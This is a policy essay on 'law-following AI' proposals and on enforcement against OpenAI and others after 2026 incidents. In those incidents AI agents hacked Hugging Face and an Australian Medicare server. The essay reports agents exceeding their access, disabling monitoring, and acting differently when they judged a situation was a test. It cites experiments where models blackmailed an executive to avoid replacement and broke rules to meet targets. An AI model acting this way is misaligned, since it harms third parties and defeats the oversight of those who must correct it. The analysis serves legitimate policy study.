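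*Keep the Future Human* proposes worldwide limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. Inspectors would verify compliance mainly through the few companies that make the chips, and the chips could produce cryptographic proof of how much computing went into a model. It acknowledges that the limits might have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing.

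Inspectors would also have to find chips whose locations are missing or wrong in manufacturers' records. Epoch's low estimate is that 290,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. If someone gathered that many in one place and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed, they would reach the proposed training limit in about 100 days. Such a site would draw several hundred megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records. The same chips would be harder to find if they were spread over dozens of smaller sites, and inspectors could not search every disk for a copy of an already trained model.

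## Could AI systems be made to obey the law themselves?

It would matter less that inspectors cannot search every disk for a copy of a model if the model refused to break the law wherever it ran. Some lawyers want developers to train the agent itself to refuse illegal acts, so that the limit travels with the weights. (The idea does less for open-weight models, because users can try to train the refusal out again.)

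### Law-Following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the proposal. An agent should serve its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but only within the law. It should refuse illegal orders, and it should not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, even if its principal would gain.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal too much. A henchman can look very law-abiding, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, but it will still commit a crime that is profitable and hard to trace. Some customers would prefer a henchman because they lose something whenever an agent refuses, so O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect the market to produce law-following agents on its own. They want the law to require such agents,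 at least where the stakes are high.

The proposal concentrates on central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on compensation for harm, rather than every law, and it might let an agent take some legal risks. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about its use in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. In their example, a prison warden tricks the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute. If the warden is an AI system, the statute doesn't apply because the system is not a "person", and the prisoner may have nobody to sue.

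Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating laws into code. That works badly for a phrase like "without authorization", because a programmer would have to list in advance every way of giving permission, including an email, a contract and a manager's remark in a meeting, and every way of withdrawing it. A language model can read the statute and the email and judge whether the email counts as authorization. It can also look up changes in the law or consult a lawyer.

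O'Keefe and colleagues had mixed evidence for this. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4's release in 2023, and the proposal depended on such improvement. Developers had also begun to instruct their models to obey the law. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, prohibited illegal activity.

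The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not lack legal knowledge. One of them wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but the attack went ahead.

### No law for the agent to break

The proposal faces what lawyers call the law-grounding problem. The law imposes duties on people and on organisations that act through people. A dog that bites someone does not commit an assault, and the CFAA's "whoever" does not include a program. Strictly speaking, an AI agent therefore has no legal duties, so training it to obey all of its legal duties would not constrain it.

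O'Keefe and colleagues would change the law to make agents "legal actors", meaning that the law would treat an agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it without giving it the rights of a legal person. They point out that the law already separates rights from duties in the other direction, since a baby has many rights and hardly any duties. They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by imagining a knife that could recognise a murder and retract its blade. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but they argue that it would be reasonable to require this one to retract. They acknowledge that the legal position of enslaved people is an ugly precedent for duties without rights, and they reject it as a model.

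Making AI agents legal actors would also help claimants in court. A claimant seeking to hold a company liable for its agent, as it would be for an employee, could then point to a duty the agent had broken.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks this is the easier half of the proposal, because European law already has similar arrangements. A Spanish investment fund is not a legal person, but it has its own tax number and assets, and claimants can sue it. Britain's authorised unit trusts are comparable, and regulators must approve both before they operate. An AI agent could likewise have its own fund, and its victims could claim against it. However, a person or company would have to put the money in, and so would still bear the cost.

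The alternative is to leave the law unchanged and ask what a human in the agent's place would owe. O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defined law-following AI this way. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the main routes to legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. A developer can adopt the human standard without waiting for a legislature. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use it, describing a danger from frontier models as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

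A person's guilt usually depends on their state of mind, and scholars disagree about whether software can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could infer an AI agent's intention from its instructions, training and written reasoning, or could ignore the mental element and ask only whether the agent did the prohibited thing. They would mark such an offence with an asterisk to distinguish it from the version that applies to people.

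### An agent finds a login

Suppose a wholesaler in Texas asks its AI agent to reconcile the month's invoices by six o'clock. Three invoices from an Irish supplier are missing. In an old email thread, the agent finds a username and password for the supplier's billing system, which a supplier employee had sent to a colleague and copied to the wholesaler by mistake. The agent could finish the job in a minute by logging in, but nobody has told it whether it may.

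| What the developer trained the agent to do | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Avoid legal trouble for its principal | Logs in if the supplier is unlikely to notice |
| Obey the duties that the law now imposes on agents | Logs in, because it has none |
| Obey a new statute that extends the CFAA to agents as legal actors | Leaves the login alone |
| Do what a human clerk in its place would have to do | Leaves the login alone, because a clerk who used it would be intentionally entering a computer without authorisation |
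| Avoid the prohibited act, whatever its state of mind | Leaves the login alone, along with any other login it is unsure about |

In the last three rows, the agent should tell the wholesaler which invoices are missing and ask the supplier for them.

The bottom two rows differ when the agent makes a mistake. If the email had seemed to offer the login to the wholesaler's accounts team, a clerk who honestly relied on it would probably have committed no crime, because the clerk did not mean to enter without permission. An agent held to the clerk's standard could make the same mistake. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar one when it uploaded its malicious package after concluding that its surroundings were staged. A person who sincerely believed that might also have had a defence. A rule about conduct is therefore safer for containment than a perfect imitation of human criminal law, though the agent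 would ask for permission more often.

The supplier's system would not have helped, because the password was valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the protocols agents use to identify themselves can show that an agent had technical permission, but not under whose legal authority it acted. The paper proposes external checks. An independent registry would tie each agent to a legally responsible person or company, and software would compare each act with the agent's legal terms and the legislation in force before allowing it. This relies less on the agent's training, but it can't do much about an agent that nobody has registered or one that gets around the checking software.

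### Whose law, and how strictly?

An agent built to obey the law must still determine which law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the laws of the places where the agent operates and where its servers, its developer, its user and the people it affects are located. In the invoice example, the choice hardly matters because Texas and Ireland both prohibit unauthorised access. It would matter if an American court ordered the wholesaler to hand over records that European data-protection law forbade it to transfer.

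Defenders reply that moral principles are worse. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) argues that law comes from a limited set of recognised sources, tends to be more precise than moral rules, and has courts to settle disagreements. The comparison is fair if the alternative is training an agent on its developer's values. But a court may take years to settle a point that an agent has to decide in seconds, so the agent needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as stopping to ask, and someone has to decide how much doubt triggers that rule.

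Hernandez Delgado raises a harder problem about wording and purpose. An agent trained to follow a law's wording may look for the nearest act that the wording allows but that defeats the law's purpose. An agent trained to follow the purpose has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the moral disagreements that the law was supposed to avoid. The second concern seems overstated. Judges interpret the purposes of laws every day without first agreeing on a moral theory, and the core prohibitions seldom require much interpretation, as with the supplier's password, which was clearly not meant for the wholesaler.

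Lawmakers also write many laws expecting that they won't be completely enforced. A city may ban stopping on a busy street and expect its wardens to ignore a van that unloads for thirty seconds. If every delivery company's agent refused to plan such a stop, the ban would become much stricter than the council intended. The Cambridge workshop behind the Lawfare report discussed this danger as "perfect enforcement". Limiting the duty to serious laws removes most trivial cases, and so does letting agents take small legal risks. An agent that refuses a task, rather than reporting its user to the police, also leaves the user free to do it in person. This freedom will be worth less if people come to depend on agents for most of their work.

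The most serious political objection is that a law-following agent is only as good as the government that writes its laws. O'Keefe and colleagues see such agents as protection against tyranny. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Law-following agents would also refuse, whereas AI henchmen would comply. This protection works against a leader who breaks the constitution, but much less well against one who has enough votes to change it first. The argument that democratic laws are more legitimate than a company's values also fails where the laws are not democratic. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", which leaves developers free to make an agent also refuse some lawful acts.

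*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adds that future agents may not only be subject to the law but also use contracts and courts for their own tasks. AI systems can already draft legislation and interpret contracts, and agents that help write or enforce the law could influence the rules that bind them. Human law was also not written with such agents in mind. For example, a right to file a claim is harmless when each claim takes a person an afternoon, but an agent could lawfully file thousands in a morning.

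### Why punishment does not help much

A legal duty usually comes with a penalty, but an AI agent has no liberty to lose, and any money it holds is someone else's. If it doesn't care what happens to it, a threat gives it no reason to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues treat this as an argument for their proposal, because a developer can shape an agent's behaviour directly, which nobody can do with a human official.

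AI agents have been compared with companies, which the law also restrains through their structure. A state grants a company its charter only for lawful purposes, directors who deliberately make it break the law violate their duties, and a court can dissolve it for repeated offences. However, these restraints work because companies are made up of people who fear losing their jobs or going to prison.

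Gabriel Weil has proposed giving agents something to lose. In a draft scheme that Hernandez Delgado describes, human intermediaries would make a contract with a second person, who would provide a benefit if the agent performed as agreed. The intermediaries would make a non-binding promise to pass the benefit on in whatever form the agent asked for. This might work with an agent that had stable wishes and believed the promise, but a developer could not safely assume either.

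So the duty on the agent would mostly serve as a standard for judging people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest penalties for those who build or use AI henchmen and, for the riskiest uses, a requirement to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. The law would still rely on people fearing the penalty.

### What happens under pressure

Experiments so far suggest that it would be difficult to prove that an AI system will obey the law. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from its messages that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it that afternoon. Nobody told the agent to threaten him, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

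The researchers then added direct instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage. In the comparison they reported, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs. The instructions helped a lot but did not reliably prevent what most countries treat as a crime. The scenario was artificial and left the agent few other ways to protect its position, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail anyone at an ordinary company. Developers have also since replaced these models.

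A benchmark that Li and colleagues published in December 2025 used more ordinary pressure. It gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Some versions ordered the agent to reach the target, and others only rewarded it for doing so. The models' violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of the twelve between 30% and 50%. When asked separately to judge their actions, the models often recognised them as wrong. The benchmark mixes legal rules with ethical ones, so it does not test obedience to the law alone. The 1.3% rate is encouraging because it shows that a developer can do far better than most of them had.

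In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Köbis and colleagues had participants delegate tasks, including reporting income for tax, to a human or a language model. Some participants told their delegate to cheat. Most of the models usually obeyed a blunt instruction to cheat fully, whereas fewer than half of the human delegates did. This supports the worry that AI systems could act as henchmen, although the sums were small and the tax was part of a game.

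These results come from agents that researchers were watching, and an agent may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Lynch and colleagues looked for this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested. A safety inspector who ran only obvious tests would have found a rate much closer to the lower figure.

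Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends a benchmark to detect changes in lawful behaviour between settings, and monitoring after release.

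A regulator would also need a very large number of tests. If an agent commits no violations in 3,000 independent runs, the regulator can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about one in 1,000. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day could pass that test and still break the law up to 100 times a day. To lower that limit to one violation a day, the regulator would need about 300,000 runs without a violation. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the agent's real work and the agent behaves the same way in both.

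## How well are these laws enforced?

Nobody can yet prove that an agent will obey the law, so limiting it still depends on officials enforcing the law against its developer. By early December 2026, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, several authorities were investigating OpenAI and California had sued it. No authority had announced a conviction or a fine over any of the 2026 incidents.

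| Authority | Power | Step taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Justice Department | Investigate and prosecute under the CFAA | No investigation announced by late September | No charges by mid-October |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demand documents and testimony; act against unfair or deceptive practices | Demands sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October | Investigation open |
| California Attorney General | Sue under state law, including SB 53 | Subpoena around 1 October; lawsuit on 16 November | No ruling yet |
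| Attorneys general of Alabama and Delaware | Investigate under state law | Subpoenas to OpenAI, reported in August and November | Investigations open |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Request information, evaluate models and impose fines | OpenAI reported the July attack to the AI Office | Power to fine began on 2 August, after the attack |
| Australian Federal Police | Investigate crimes | None over the Medicare breach | No criminal investigation |
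| Australian government | Propose new laws | Review of the breach; 18 recommendations accepted on 10 November | Legislation planned for 2027 |
| US Senate | Question companies, hold hearings and pass laws | Senator Hawley's inquiry; hearing on 30 September | No agreement on next steps |

### Federal authorities in the United States

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, reports that the FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Two months later, the FBI still had not announced an investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that he wanted to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the authorities could not punish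 people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered.

OpenAI fits neither of Patel's two categories, because it did not build its agents to commit crimes or lose them to a criminal. A careless developer falls between the two. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, says in the same article that the Justice Department has statutes for a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Patel is probably right that a conviction would be hard to get, because the CFAA requires intentional access. But an investigation could establish what OpenAI's staff knew in June and early July, and a case would depend on that evidence. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, found no criminal charges by 13 October.

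The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas two weeks after confirming its investigation, and that they cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says they also cover marketing materials, and that the FTC plans to seek testimony from top executives. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it.

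Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Such an inquiry can embarrass a company and lead to a bill, but senators cannot impose a penalty themselves.

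### The states and SB 53

SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or undermining the company, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds developers to the commitments they write themselves, unclear wording can help a developer defend against an accusation like this one.

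In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. He based both claims on older and much broader laws, not on SB 53, the state's AI statute. He wants OpenAI to give up any profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wants a court to order the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. If he wins, the court will have used general business law to impose a more direct duty of containment than SB 53 does.

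Alabama opened its investigation in August. According to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026), the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer-protection law by failing to ensure that its products were safe. Alabama had also joined other states in demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could test responsibly. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware served a subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

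Consumer law fits this case poorly because Hugging Face was not harmed as OpenAI's customer. The states therefore have to argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safety or exposed people in their states to danger. The first argument works best against companies that promise a lot, so a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

A few days before California's suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them halt further AI development, which is more than any authority has sought.

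### Europe and Australia

OpenAI already had duties under the AI Act in July, but the Commission could not yet fine it, so a fine for the attack itself looks unlikely. The AI Office can ask a company for documents without announcing it, so officials may be asking questions even though Brussels has said nothing publicly.

The Australian case shows that an incident can lead to no enforcement even when the victim is the state. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and had not begun a criminal investigation. It saw no need for further action, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government could have made a formal report itself, since the server that OpenAI's agent entered belonged to a government agency, Services Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese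 called the direct implications minor. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had reached personal information, which leaves a privacy regulator with little to investigate.

The government has instead promised new law. It plans an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and it will consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would avoid the problem of intent, because prosecutors would only have to prove what the company had failed to do. The government has not yet introduced the legislation, which would come too late for the June breach.

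### Why enforcement lags

Authorities mostly learn about incidents from the companies they are supposed to police. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report incidents, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so. (Their evidence is reported in ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech article based on Reuters.) OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

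Australia has accepted recommendations that officials consider a deadline for reporting incidents, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no duty and set no start date. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. That seems sensible, because a company that reports an incident now provides evidence against itself and gets nothing in return.

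The developer also holds the evidence. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of billions of test and training runs that no outside office could have done without its help. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that California's figure of more than 80 losses of control counts cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. Bonta says the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them.

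Enforcement might have gaps even when a company cooperates fully. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI discovered agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Krishnan reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that agents now work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. An investigator who obtained the logs would need similar software to read them, and staff who could tell when that software was wrong. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people?" about his government's plan.

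Few such people work for regulators. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had just over 125 staff, and many of them promote AI research and adoption rather than supervise developers. The FTC's chairman told Congress in May 2025 that his agency had about 1,200 employees and would shrink to about 1,100. Its staff handle fraud, privacy and competition across most of the American economy. Offices of this size can manage a few big cases, and California took only four months to file one. But they would struggle to inspect every developer's test machines regularly, though such inspections might prevent an incident.

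Procedures are slow compared with agents. The agent entered the Medicare portal early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened once OpenAI finally sent its email:

- Staff at Services Australia opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.
- They confirmed the flaw on the fifth day.
- The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it after nine days.

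This response was fairly quick for a government, but the agent had finished long before. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says that attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years. If he is even roughly right, an authority that waits for a report will nearly always act too late to prevent the damage.

Slowness matters less for penalties than for emergency powers, because a fine can affect how the developer runs its next test even if it comes after the attack. Five months is also a short time for a big case. Italy took 19 months to go from its order against ChatGPT to a fine, which a court then annulled. The lack of penalties by December is therefore weak evidence that there will never be any.

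Governments are also reluctant to burden an industry they want to keep. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and most Republicans at the Senate hearing put competition with China first. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate crimes. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but he also sits on a White House task force that, according to Engadget, is mainly about American leadership in the industry. Australia, a much smaller market, hopes AI companies will train models there because it thinks this would give its officials more influence over them.

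The reluctance has limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed giving AI companies the exemption from liability he said they were asking for. In an Associated Press–NORC poll, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast. States can also act while federal prosecutors hold back, as California, Alabama and Delaware have done.

Dependence on the companies for information seems the most damaging of these causes, because more staff and faster procedures would help little if an authority did not know about an incident.

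### What a penalty would cost

Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion. That figure is an unaudited projection from recent sales, but it indicates the scale of a leading developer. At that rate, the company takes in about $178 million a day.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's unfair-competition law, per violation | $2,500 | 1.2 seconds |
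| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch bill, most violations, per day | $2 million | 16 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch bill, emergency provisions, per day | $20 million | 2.7 hours, or 11% of the day's revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, here $1.95 billion | 11 days |

Suppose this developer could release a new model now, or spend two weeks securing its tests first. If the model would add 1% to its revenue, waiting would cost about $25 million in sales. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is too small to make the delay worthwhile, even if the state were certain to impose it and only a tenth of those sales were profit. Under the AI Act, a developer that expected any fine to be the maximum would have reason to give up the full $25 million if waiting lowered its chance of being fined by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

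The AI Act's maximum fine is a little less severe than it looks. The percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, so a company whose revenue had tripled since then would risk only about 1% of its current revenue. The Commission also has to keep a fine proportionate and then collect the money. European authorities have not managed to collect from Clearview AI. Still, a developer with many European customers could hardly ignore the fine.

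The small American penalties can add up. California is seeking the $2,500 per violation from each defendant and has named two OpenAI entities, so 80 violations by each would cost them $400,000 in total, equal to a little over three minutes of revenue at the rate above.

Court orders are a bigger threat than these fines. An order to give up profits has no fixed limit, and an order to stop certain tests until the sandbox was secure could delay a product for weeks. On the assumptions above, a two-week delay would cost 25 times the maximum SB 53 fine.

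### What the companies did without being fined

The companies made many changes before anyone punished them. OpenAI published technical and independent reports on the July attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July and searched its records for break-ins that the victims had not noticed.

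The order of events suggests that the threat of punishment explains only part of this. OpenAI identified itself as the attacker on 21 July, but by then Hugging Face had published its own account, told the police and matched the stolen credentials. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Anthropic had more choice. It began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and nobody has reported that an authority asked it to. Its lawyers may have worried about the consequences of not looking, but the company also had a reputation for safety to protect.

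Even without the risk of a lawsuit, OpenAI would have had a practical reason to tighten security, because its agents had taken over some machines in its research cluster.

The prospect of legal action probably mattered more from August onwards. The states demanded that OpenAI stop its tests in the same month that OpenAI announced the slowdown. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike open-ended lawsuits. An investigation can therefore influence a company even when the likely fine is trivial. But the share sale would also have made OpenAI sensitive to bad publicity and worried customers, so the timing cannot show which pressure led to the slowdown.

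Disclosure was much less reliable when no outsider knew about the incident and no law clearly required a report. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the hijacked German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, did not report the flood of packages on RubyGems to the AI Office, and took four weeks to tell Australia what it had found. These cases suggest that voluntary disclosure depends a good deal on the chance of being found out. A duty to report would raise that chance only if outsiders could check the company's logs.
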